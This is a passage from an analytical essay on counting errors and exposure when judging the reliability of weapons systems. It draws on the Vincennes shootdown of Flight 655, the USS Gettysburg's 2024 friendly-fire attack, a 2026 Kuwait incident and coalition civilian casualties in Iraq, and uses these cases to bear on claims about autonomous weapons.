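
The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, exchanged radar information with the Vincennes, but its captain, David Carlson, reached a different conclusion. According to an article published by the US Naval Institute, he judged the aircraft harmless because it was slow, was climbing and gave off no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Carlson assumed that the more advanced cruiser knew something he did not, and kept his assessment to himself. He had an easier task, since his ship was not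 in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Still, his assessment suggests that the available data could support the correct conclusion.

The attack on the Stark had also changed the conditions Rogers faced. The Stark's crew had assumed that the Iraqi fighter would fly past, and the ship never fired. The Pentagon then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. The Stark failed on demand, because it did not stop an attack. The Vincennes made the opposite error by firing when it was not under attack from the aircraft it hit. Efforts to reduce either kind of error can increase the other, so a record from before the rules changed would not have been a safe guide to the risk afterwards.

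### Counting the machine, or the machine and its crew

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's report. He wrote that Aegis, the combat system linking the ship's radar, computers and missiles, "performed as designed". He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a human judgement. The tapes support him on the main point, since the computer had the airliner's altitude, course and civilian code right.

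A claim about malfunctions of Aegis would therefore score the event as zero. A claim about unintended engagements by the ship and its crew would score it as one. Aegis had run almost without a break since the ship reached the Gulf, which is nearly 800 hours if one starts from its first patrol on 1 June. The same hours thus give either no failures in 800 hours or one in 800. Both missiles hit, so a claim about missile accuracy would even record two successes. Tom Amlie, an Air Force analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range*, said that this type of missile had scored only one earlier hit in combat. By that count the airliner doubled its total. (Amlie seems to have left out an Iranian F-4 fighter that missiles from the cruiser USS Wainwright had damaged in April.)

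The count of zero malfunctions depends on how malfunction is defined. On 3 July one console and one of the ship's close-in guns were out of order. A later check of the IFF antenna found that one of its 16 phase shifters, the parts that steer the beam, had no power. Technicians said this could let in occasional signals from the side. Fogarty concluded that no equipment fault had contributed to the shootdown, so the count is zero only if it excludes faults that did not contribute.

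There is a good case for counting only the machine's errors. Its maker does not choose or train the crew, and a buyer comparing two systems wants to know how the systems themselves differ. On 3 July the machine was also more accurate than the crew. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data from the ship's computer, he might not have fired. Blaming Aegis for the crew's error could lead a navy to replace a sound radar and keep the practices that caused the error.

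The passengers, however, faced the risk from the ship's crew and equipment together, as will anyone who flies near a similar ship. The design also contributed to the crew's errors. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he depended on spoken reports. The IFF equipment did not follow the selected aircraft unless an operator adjusted it by hand. If Cox is right, the computer also changed a track number that people were still using. Crowe himself recommended showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and other display changes. A malfunction count leaves out errors that occur when a system works as designed but is easy to misread.

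One could draw the boundary wider still, to include the command's orders and equipment. Each ship had only one radio suitable for talking to airliners. It was tuned to the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour. The US Naval Institute article also blames Rogers for pursuing the gunboats at full speed, which took the Vincennes into Iranian waters and left less time to identify nearby aircraft. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The wide boundary is the right one for forecasting how often such ships will hit airliners, because all these conditions affect the risk, but investigators need to separate the causes to decide what to repair.

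The case for a machine-only claim is much weaker when the weapon identifies targets itself. Crowe could defend Aegis by saying that identification was not its function. It is a function of an autonomous weapon, so mistaking an airliner for a fighter is a failure of the machine even if every circuit works. A manufacturer might still argue that the software had followed its design, for example if it was designed to attack any aircraft that left an enemy airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings. Flight 655 met all three conditions. The claim therefore needs to define failure by what the weapon hits, not by whether the software followed its rules.

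People would still choose those rules, load the airline timetables and decide where to switch the weapon on. A wrong setting can bring down an airliner, just as a wrong identification can, so the reliability claim should cover the settings too. If a supervisor can veto each shot but has less than four minutes to do so, it is fairest to count a mistaken shot as one error by the weapon and supervisor together, and to record the cause separately. The manufacturer can then report its own share of the errors if it also reports the total.

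Software might have done better on 3 July, since it would have had the correct altitude and felt no stress, but correct data did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. Iranian military aircraft had sent civilian codes and followed airline routes, and American commanders worried about suicide attacks by aircraft that behaved normally until the last moment. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, as the Los Angeles Times explained, but it cannot tell a neutral from an enemy. Software that never fired on an aircraft with a civilian code would have spared Flight 655, but any attacker could have escaped fire by sending one.

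### Missiles, challenges and flights

The available denominators for the Stark come from Iraqi operations. According to another US Naval Institute article, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions and struck 40 ships in the previous nine months. Counting the Stark as one mistake on top of that record gives a rate of about 1 in 330 missions or 1 in 40 ships struck. Neither rate measures the danger to neutrals very well. Iraqi aircraft passed over American warships every day, and each of those flights was an opportunity for the same error, but there is no published count of them. The 40 ships may also have included neutral merchant vessels that Iraq attacked on purpose, which would count as harm to neutrals but not as unintended engagements.

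Fogarty's report has better figures for the American side. Ships of the task force issued 150 challenges to aircraft between 2 June and 2 July 1988. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial ones. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, which comes to about 4,600 from 2 June to 3 July. Adding Flight 655 to the challenges gives these rates:

| Exposure unit | Amount | Rate of attacks on airliners |
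|---|---|---|
| Engagements of aircraft by the Vincennes | 1 | 1 in 1 |
| Challenges to aircraft | 151 | 1 in 151 |
| Challenges to commercial aircraft | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Commercial flights in the Gulf | About 4,600 | 1 in 4,600 |

The first row covers only the Vincennes, which had never been in combat before, and the others cover the whole task force. Counting missiles instead of engagements would make the first row 2 in 2, although both missiles came from one decision to attack one aircraft. Including the Wainwright's attack on the F-4 would make that row 1 in 2, which is hardly more informative. The challenge figures assume one challenge per aircraft. If the navy counted radio calls instead, the number of aircraft was smaller, since Flight 655 alone received about ten calls.

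These rates also overstate what anyone could have known in advance, because the accident itself decides where the period ends. The evening of 2 July is a fairer point from which to judge the evidence. By then the task force had made 150 challenges without attacking an airliner. Using the formula for a clean record, the upper bound on the error rate was 2% per challenge. But only two of the challenged aircraft were airliners, and for two trials the bound is:

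1 − 0.05^(1/2) = 78%

The record would have been unsurprising even if the task force had a three-in-four chance of shooting down any airliner it challenged. The other 148 challenges were not relevant trials because none involved an airliner.

One of those two airliners was probably British Airways Flight 147, which USS Halyburton challenged on 8 June as it was landing at Dubai. The pilot obeyed the order to turn and came dangerously close to another civilian aircraft. The US definition would not count this incident because the ship did not engage the airliner, but it shows a weakness in using challenges as the exposure unit. A ship could lower its error rate per challenge by challenging more airliners that it never considered shooting, and the extra challenges would make flying more dangerous.

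Dividing by all flights has the opposite problem, because the task force never considered most of them possible threats. It challenged only about 1 commercial flight in 2,200, and many others must have passed too high or too far away to cause concern. A count of flights within missile range would be better, but Fogarty's report does not give one. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July, but this figure covers a different area and a period after the accident.

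The ship's patrol log allows a rough count for one route. The Vincennes patrolled the western side of the strait on 1–8 June and 12–16 June. Flight 655 ran every Sunday and Tuesday, so if the late-June timetable already applied, four departures fell within those patrols. The flight on 3 July was the fifth, which makes the rate 1 in 5. That is much closer to the risk that mattered than 1 in 4,600, but the five flights differed, because the ship was in a gun battle during only one.

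### What a quiet watch can teach

The most useful measure of exposure would be the number of civilian flights that come within range while the ship is fighting. The Vincennes encountered one such flight and shot it down. Its earlier weeks in the Gulf could show that the radar kept working and that the crew could follow airliners when nothing else was happening, but they gave almost no information about how the crew would respond to an approaching airliner, a report of an F-14 and a jammed gun at the same time.

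A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose that 1 flight in 5,000 passes a warship during a fight, which is roughly the frequency in June 1988, and that the crew would shoot down every such flight. The chance of getting through 4,000 flights, or about four weeks, without an error would be:

(1 − 1/5,000)^4,000 = 45%

A crew certain to make the mistake would therefore have an almost even chance of a clean record. The rule of three would give that record an upper bound of 3 errors in 4,000 flights. This bound is correct for the same mix of quiet and fighting, but it does not limit the error rate during a fight. To show that the error rate during a fight is below 10%, the ship would need about 30 error-free flights during fighting. If 1 flight in 5,000 occurs during a fight, this would take about 150,000 flights, or nearly three years of Gulf traffic.

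Experience from uneventful periods can also mislead. Rogers had noticed that airliners normally flew along the centre line of their routes, so he found it suspicious that Flight 655 was three or four miles to the side. The route was 20 miles wide, and the flight was well inside it. Software trained on the same weeks of traffic could learn the same false rule, and the error would stay hidden until an airliner flew off the centre line at a dangerous moment.

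Exercises can supply some of the missing trials if they test whether crews can tell airliners from enemy aircraft. In May 1988, off the Philippines, the Vincennes had practised against 17 attacking aircraft amid ordinary air traffic. The crew told friend from enemy mainly by a secure military IFF signal, which could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in future missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated enemies. About 30 such flights without a mistake would support the 10% bound, at least for crews who know the attack is simulated.

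## The USS Gettysburg's attack on US aircraft in 2024

The secure IFF signal that the Vincennes's crew relied on in that exercise can fail, and such a fault contributed to another American cruiser's attack on US aircraft. Early on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. The cruiser's crew mistook American F/A-18 Super Hornet jets, returning to the carrier, for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew shot one down, narrowly missed a second and targeted a third without firing. All the aircrew survived.

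People identified the targets and the captain gave the order to fire, so the attack did not test targeting software. It is useful here because about a minute of shooting can count as zero to three errors.

### How the crew came to fire

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many redactions. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier strike group, but *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew did not help plan that night's air strikes on Yemen, and several people on watch did not know when the jets would leave or return. The Houthis then retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to air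 defence. The captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it, Marine Corps Times reported.

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have identified the jets as friendly, but both had been unreliable for weeks. IFF sometimes showed old data, and sometimes it did not show the secure replies or failed to match them to the ship's other tracking data. Link 16, a radio network over which aircraft report their position and identity, went down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

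The watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were coming back. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know IFF had malfunctioned. This made the fault more dangerous, because they could treat a missing friendly reply as evidence that an aircraft was not a friend, even though the fault could have caused it. The operators also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

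The first missile went towards a Super Hornet that was serving as a tanker, refuelling other jets in the air. Its two crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the whole group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then the Gettysburg had fired at a second jet, which had taken fuel from the first a short while before. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind, close enough to shake the jet. (The Washington Times instead reported that the missile deactivated before impact.)

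Investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised the crew for trusting the ship's technology too much, and the admiral in charge of the group for not stopping the second shot. On the Vincennes, the crew got the airliner's details wrong even though the computer had them right. The Gettysburg's equipment and crew both failed, so a reliability claim about the machine alone could not easily exclude this attack.

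### Zero, one, two or three errors

The result depends on which of these a claim counts:

| What the claim counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 |
| Friendly aircraft lost | 1 |
| Friendly aircraft engaged | 2 |
| Friendly aircraft targeted | 3 |

The attack counts as one unintended engagement under the 2012 wording of the US directive, which required damage, and as two under the 2023 wording, because the ship used force against two jets. Neither wording covers the third jet, since the crew never fired at it. As in the bakery case, a strained reading could hold that the captain did intend to hit the objects he fired at. That reading would reduce the count to zero under either wording, but a definition that excluded this attack would be of little use for measuring fratricide.

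The loss also exceeds the $10 million threshold for a catastrophic loss in MIL-STD-882E. The Navy did not disclose the value of the jet the Gettysburg shot down, but it valued another F/A-18F from the same squadron, lost in May 2025, at $60 million. The near miss cost nothing beyond the missile, but under the standard it still indicates a catastrophic hazard.

The count of three is the least certain. Marine Corps Times wrote that the crew "targeted" the third Super Hornet, whereas Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) describes the ship as having "tracked" it. Warships track almost everything in range, so tracking a friendly jet is not an error, but targeting one is. If the crew targeted the jet and then held fire because they recognised it, the case is partly a success, but if they just hadn't fired yet, it is a third error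 that stopped before launch.

### Whether to count near misses

The second jet shows how much luck can affect a count of losses. Its crew nearly ejected. "Give it one more second," the pilot said, with a hand on the ejection handle, and investigators later concluded that ejecting would have been justified. If they had ejected, the Navy would have lost two aircraft with only one hit, although the ship's crew would have made the same mistakes.

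Something similar may have happened on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). It was unclear whether anything hit the jet. If a missile missed and the pilot ejected to escape it, a count of hits would omit a lost aircraft. If the other aircraft never fired, the loss might not be an unintended engagement under either version of the directive, because nobody had used force.

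The argument for the 2023 wording applies here. A commander who wants to know how often a ship will fire on friendly jets learns as much from the missile that missed as from the one that hit, and counting both doubles the very small amount of data available.

There are reasonable objections to counting near misses. Someone who wants to forecast deaths or lost aircraft cannot treat a miss as a loss. Near misses also go unreported more easily than lost jets, which are hard to hide. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) reports that CENTCOM's first statement mentioned only the jet that was shot down, and that the attack on the second came to light two days later through Fox News. In January 2025 the Navy's second most senior officer said the ship had "fired on US Navy F/A-18s", in the plural, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy’s vice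 chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release that December, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), finally used the words "near miss". If near misses count, a navy that records them honestly will look worse than one that does not, and its error rate may rise just because its reporting improves.

"Near" is also vague. The missile missed by about 100 feet, but a miss by two miles could come from the same bad decision. It is better to ignore the distance and count every launch against a friendly aircraft, which gives two errors for the Gettysburg. Losses can then be forecast in a second step:

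losses per engagement = errors per engagement × chance that an error destroys the aircraft

The second factor was 1 in 2 that night, though two shots are far too few to estimate it. An autonomous weapon could reduce the reporting problem, because its software can log every decision to fire, provided that someone outside the programme can read the log. Cases like the third jet are useful for finding faults, but they belong in a separate list, because adding them to the launches would mix errors that the crew or software caught with errors that nobody caught.

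### Two in 380

In January 2025 the Navy reported that its ships had fought 380 engagements in the Red Sea, firing 220 missiles and 160 shells. The two mistaken shots equal 0.5% of the engagements and 0.9% of the missiles fired. The missile rate is the fairer comparison because both mistaken shots were missiles.

In the first total, the Navy seems to have counted each round as an engagement, since 220 missiles and 160 shells add up to exactly 380. But ships often fire several rounds at a single target. If, hypothetically, they used two missiles or five shells per target, the 380 rounds would come to 142 engagements (110 with missiles and 32 with guns), and the error rate would be 1.4%.

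The totals may not include the two missiles that the Gettysburg fired at the Super Hornets. If they do not, adding the missiles raises the denominators to 382 and 222, but the rates still round to 0.5% and 0.9%.

More importantly, the totals do not show how many missiles were fired when friendly aircraft were within range, and only those shots could have been this error. If friendly jets were within range for only 1 missile in 10, the relevant record is 2 errors in 22 missiles, or 9%. The totals also omit every friendly jet that flew past a warship safely. A carrier launches and recovers aircraft day after day, so the error rate per friendly sortie was probably far below 0.5%. That rate would be the best measure of a pilot's risk in flying home, but the totals do not provide it.

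They also combine many ships and crews. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg had been in the Red Sea for only a few days. Counting only the night of the attack gives a very different result. The carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones that night, an official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Adding the two Super Hornets makes six targets, a third of them friendly. This fraction leaves out shots that missed hostile targets, and the night was chosen only because the attack happened, so it exaggerates the danger.

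The record is also out of date. The Navy found that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and since the attack it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes also used. The Navy could fairly argue that 0.9% overstates the error rate of the corrected software, but then the other 218 missiles would not automatically count as evidence for that software either.

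### Two shots from one mistake

The formula for an upper bound assumes independent trials, and the Gettysburg's two shots were not independent. If they had been, with an error rate of 2 in 220, the chance that both would be errors would have been:

(2/220)² = 1 in 12,100

Once the crew had made the first error, the second was quite likely, because the same people were looking at the same screens with the same broken IFF and still believed that all the friendly jets had landed. About a minute was too short for most of this to change. A first error can also prevent a second, as it would have here if the radio call had reached the captain in time and he had stopped firing.

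Statisticians call such linked events clustered. A standard correction for clustering replaces the number of trials, *n*, with a smaller effective number:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, the trials are independent and *n* stays the same. If ρ is 1, every trial in a cluster has the same result, so each cluster counts as one trial. For example, if all 220 missiles had been fired in pairs that always succeeded or failed together, the effective number of trials would be 220/2 = 110, with one failure.

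The error rate would still be 0.9%, but the range of rates compatible with the record would be wider. The lower bound is the counterpart of the upper bound, the rate at which a record this bad or worse would have only a 5% chance:

| Assumption | Record | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missile is independent | 2 in 220 | 0.16% | 2.8% |
| Missiles come in matched pairs | 1 in 110 | 0.05% | 4.2% |

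The highest compatible rate is 17 times the lowest under the first assumption and about 90 times the lowest under the second. Two errors therefore don't pin down the rate better than one. The second shot shows that a mistake can repeat, but it provides little evidence about how often the first mistake will happen.

Missiles fired from the same ship on the same night share a crew and a set of faults, even when they are fired hours apart. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.2 within each cluster, 220 missiles would give about as much information as 79 independent ones. Because the IFF fault was common across the fleet, even missiles from different ships were not fully independent.

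One way around the problem is to divide the number of incidents by the number of attacks, since both occur as separate episodes. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigation includes a chart of more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy since October 2023. One friendly fire incident in 200 attacks is again 0.5%, with an upper bound of just over 2%. This is a better match between events and exposure, although one night can bring several attacks. The rate does not show how many aircraft an incident will endanger, so a full claim also needs the typical size of an incident.

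### Three aircraft over Kuwait

The size of an incident mattered even more on 2 March 2026, when three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait during the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) called it one "apparent friendly fire incident" and blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested missiles fired from the ground. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal then quoted an American official as saying that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets. A second official said that Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. CENTCOM had not confirmed this account when Ryan described it in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

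If the account is right, one pilot made three engagements in a single incident, and three aircraft were lost. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counts aircraft. It lists three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire and one destroyed over Iran in April, so friendly fire caused 75% of the F-15E losses. Counted by incident, the share is one of two, or 50%. If the eight aircraft damaged by September are also counted, friendly fire accounts for 3 in 12, or 25%. None of these percentages is an error rate, because the number of F-15E flights near Kuwaiti fighters is missing, and friendly fire's share of losses can rise just because the enemy hits fewer aircraft.

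The three losses matter for estimating the danger to American pilots. But a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, so the losses do not count against American weapons crews, and the US directive does not govern how Kuwait uses its aircraft.

How closely the three shots were linked depends on the cause. Video suggests that the fighter fired from close range, probably with heat-seeking missiles. In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot said that somebody might launch one missile by accident, but added, "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" This is a good argument against three separate accidental launches, but a weaker one against a single false belief. A pilot who had decided, or whom a ground controller had told, that the formation was Iranian would have had a reason to fire at all three aircraft. But each shot at close range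 gave him another chance to recognise an F-15E, and he would have had to miss every one. TWZ also raised the possibility of a deliberate attack, which would not be an error, but found it hard to believe.

*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian airmen said on state television in June that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base. They had an obvious interest in taking the credit. If they are telling the truth, the Kuwaiti pilot had real enemy aircraft to look for, which would make it easier to understand how he formed one mistaken belief about the whole formation.

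An autonomous weapon could persist in this kind of error for longer. Software that mistakes one F-15E for an enemy will probably mistake the next one in the same conditions, and it may lack any equivalent of the second thoughts that might stop a pilot. If several launchers run the same software, all can make the same mistake at once. Testing the weapon once against each aircraft type would measure how often such a mistake begins, but not how many aircraft the weapon would destroy before somebody switched it off. That number depends on how many friendly aircraft are in range and how quickly a supervisor notices the mistake. In the Red Sea, noticing it took almost five minutes too long.

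*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the investigation into the Kuwait shootdowns was still open in late September and that the reasons for the misidentification remained unclear. Until investigators establish whether the pilot made one mistake or three, it is safest to record one incident with three aircraft lost.

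## Civilian deaths in coalition air strikes on Islamic State

In August 2014 a coalition led by the United States began bombing Islamic State, an armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. People chose the targets, so the campaign did not test targeting software, but it is relevant here because the coalition did not see many of its failures. Families under bombed houses had no direct way to alert the coalition, unlike the American aircrew over the Red Sea, who could radio that their own side was shooting at them.

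By November 2017 the coalition had acknowledged that 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about 1 in 157. That month the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published a field study in the New York Times Magazine in which about 1 in 5 strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged (Democracy Now!, 2017).

### Counting from the ground

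Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). Their rate comes from a sample of 103 strikes in three places: the town of Qayyarah, the crowded Aden district of East Mosul, and Shura, a small settlement that most civilians had left before the heaviest bombing. Gopal told The Real News that these places were broadly typical of those Islamic State had held.

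In each place they tried to find every strike, including those that hit only fighters. Starting from reports of dead civilians would have been easier, but the share of strikes that killed civilians would then have been near 100%. They described the work in *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in air wars. They went street by street, used satellite images to find damage they had missed, and excluded houses that people had demolished in revenge after Islamic State left. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and checked each reported death with local officials.

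The Iraqi air force was bombing the same area, so the investigators also had to determine who had carried out each strike. They gave the coalition the coordinates and likely dates of all 103 strikes, and coalition staff checked these against their logs. About 1 in 5 strikes had killed civilians, both in the whole sample and among those identified as the coalition's. The logs were unreliable, however. Staff sometimes replied that the coalition's nearest strike had been 600 metres away, when the coalition had posted a video of a strike in that area.

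Khan told PBS News Hour that 20 of the 103 strikes in the sample, or 19.4%, had harmed civilians. The method used to calculate the bounds for the Gettysburg's missiles gives a range of 13% to 27% for the rates compatible with this result. Even 13% is about 20 times the coalition's figure, so chance in a small sample cannot explain the gap.

The choice of places might explain some of it. Khan and Gopal think their sample understates the danger because it leaves out West Mosul, where the bombing was worse, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call them in. The coalition also had better informants around Qayyarah than in Anbar province, further south. But a survey of damaged buildings will tend to miss strikes on vehicles and on positions in open country, which presumably kill fewer civilians. The coalition's count of 14,000 strikes includes these,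 so it would be a mistake to multiply that count by one in five.

Limiting the comparison to the strikes in the sample avoids this problem. Those strikes killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of the deaths. Iraqi aircraft may have caused some of them, but 21 occurred in strikes within 50 metres of a strike recorded in the coalition's own log.

### The coalition's reply

More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition the details of every alleged death within 360 metres of a logged strike, including names, photographs and witnesses' telephone numbers. The coalition answered other questions but none about these deaths. Three weeks after publication, it had not commented publicly.

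Stephen Townsend, the American general who had commanded the coalition, had earlier defended it in general terms in *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*. He challenged anyone to find a more precise air campaign in history and blamed Islamic State for using civilians as shields. He also argued that critics relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not match the coalition's own assessments. That criticism is fair for counts that outsiders compile from social media, but it applies much less to counts by people who went from house to house.

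Townsend also gave figures that help to locate the gap. From August 2014 to July 2017 the coalition carried out 24,160 strikes in Iraq and Syria, containing 51,038 engagements. Of these engagements, 2.29% led to a report of possible civilian casualties and 0.32% to a report that the coalition judged credible. That comes to about 1,170 reports and 163 credible ones. If each report concerned a different strike, the rates per strike are:

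| What is counted | Share of strikes |
|---|---|
| Reports the coalition judged credible | 0.7% |
| All reports of civilian casualties | 4.8% |
| Harm found by Khan and Gopal | 19.4% |

If the coalition had accepted every report it received, its rate would have been seven times as high, but still only a quarter of the rate on the ground. The sevenfold gap comes from reports the coalition did not accept. The remaining fourfold gap comes mostly from harm that nobody reported to it, along with any difference between the three places and the rest of the campaign.

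### Which reports count as credible

The coalition labelled a report "non-credible" when it had too little information to conclude that a coalition strike had more likely than not caused casualties (Connecticut Public, 2017), so the report may still have been true. The coalition's statistics therefore did not distinguish between an error that nobody could prove and no error. In December 2017 the coalition finished assessing 218 reports and found 6 credible, according to CENTCOM.

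According to Townsend, the coalition had rejected 258 of 270 reports from Airwars. It rejected 119 because it had no record of a strike nearby and 60 because the date or place was too vague. The other 79 lacked evidence or were still under assessment. Rejecting the 60 is understandable, since an investigator needs a usable date and place. The 119 rejections depend on the coalition's logs, and Khan and Gopal had found strikes missing from answers based on those logs.

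### Who goes to look

The coalition identified most of the deaths it acknowledged through its own internal reports. Gopal gave the example of a pilot who releases a bomb and then sees a civilian vehicle drive into view. This kind of reporting detects harm in the open, but people inside a building are invisible from the air before and after it collapses.

Outsiders who had spoken to witnesses could have filled the gap. In Human Rights Watch's *US-led Coalition in Iraq's Lame Boast on Civilian Death Inquiries* (2017), a researcher describes offering the coalition the names of 13 people killed by a strike on Mosul and a way to contact a witness. A spokesperson did not take up the offer, replying that the coalition had considered "all reasonably available evidence".

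### What a strike is

The coalition counted any number of engagements as a single strike if they took place close together and contributed to one overall effect. According to Airwars' *Declared US-led Coalition air and artillery strikes in Iraq and Syria*, a single strike could be one aircraft dropping one bomb on a lone vehicle or several aircraft dropping dozens of weapons on a compound. The coalition did not count artillery fire as a strike when it supported advancing troops or responded to enemy guns, Air University reports.

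Khan and Gopal identified strikes from the damage left behind, so they may not have counted strikes the same way the coalition did. They might have counted two bombed houses as two strikes where the coalition counted one, or missed that aircraft had bombed the same house twice. This probably explains less of the gap than the other two causes. Townsend's totals average 2.1 engagements per strike, so switching between the units changes a rate by a factor of about two. Dividing by engagements would also lower the official rate and widen the gap.

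Comparing a rate per strike with a rate per engagement can mislead, though. In a report on the coalition's figures to the end of November 2017, Dawn compared the study's 20% with a coalition rate of 0.36%, a 56-fold gap. But the coalition had by then accepted 208 reports in 28,562 strikes, which is 0.73%. That is about twice the rate Dawn used, so Dawn's figure was almost certainly per engagement. When both rates are per strike, the gap is 27-fold.

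Counting deaths instead of harmful strikes narrows the gap between the coalition's figures and the sample's from 31-fold to 22-fold. The coalition had acknowledged 466 deaths in its 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or 1 for every 30 strikes, while the sample had 75 in 103, or about 1 for every 1.4. The coalition's acknowledged incidents killed an average of 5.2 people each, against 3.75 in the sample, perhaps because a strike that kills many people is harder to overlook.

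### The recorded rate and the true rate

An error enters the record only if somebody detects it and the force accepts that it happened. Leaving aside false reports, which a process this strict would seldom accept:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection

If the rate in the three places had held for the whole of Iraq, the chance of detection would have been:

0.64% / 19.4% = 3.3%, or about 1 in 30

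If strikes across Iraq instead killed civilians only a quarter as often as those in the sample, the true rate would be 4.9% and the chance of detection 13%. Independent figures give a similar result. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reports that by 2022 the coalition had acknowledged 1,437 deaths in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimated 8,192 to 13,243. On those totals the coalition had recorded 11% to 18% of the deaths, and Airwars will have missed some that nobody reported.

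Low detection weakens the evidence most when the record shows no errors. If *d* is the chance of detecting an error, the chance of recording none in *n* strikes is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, so the upper bound on *p* becomes about 3/(*nd*) instead of 3/*n*. Three hundred strikes without a recorded civilian death would show that the true rate was below 1% if every error were detected, but only that it was below 30% if the chance of detection were 1 in 30.

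As with near misses, better reporting makes a force look worse, because doubling the chance of detecting an error doubles the recorded error rate. Recorded rates are therefore a fair way to compare two weapons only if investigators looked equally hard for the errors of both.

An autonomous weapon's log of its shots would give an exact denominator, but the missing errors would not appear in it, because if the software mistook a civilian for a fighter, the log would record an attack on a fighter.

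### Expected harm, excess harm and mistaken targets

Civilian deaths from air strikes fall into three groups, and a claim has to specify which of them it covers.

Planners expect some attacks to kill civilians, and the law of war allows these attacks if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. If a commander bombs a mortar position expecting to kill two civilians next door, and two die, a reliability engineer would not count the deaths as a failure.

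Other strikes hit a real military target but do more harm than planners expected, as when a civilian vehicle drives into the target area after the pilot has released the bomb. The US directive on autonomous weapons covers such deaths only through its phrase about unacceptable collateral damage.

In the third group, the attacker mistakes civilians for fighters. On the night of 20 September 2015, the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, badly injuring Basim Razzo, an engineer, and killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. An internal investigation found no evidence that the family supported Islamic State, according to Nieman Storyboard's *The Uncounted* (2018), an essay on how Khan and Gopal told the story. The investigation concluded that the coalition might have confused the houses with a nearby former military facility that Islamic State had occupied and then abandoned.

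The coalition had planned this strike in advance and watched the houses by drone, in short stints over three days. The observers saw nothing openly suspicious, but they did see men open a gate for a guest and judged this consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but women in the city rarely went out under Islamic State, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. Software that relied on the same signs would probably have reached the same conclusion.

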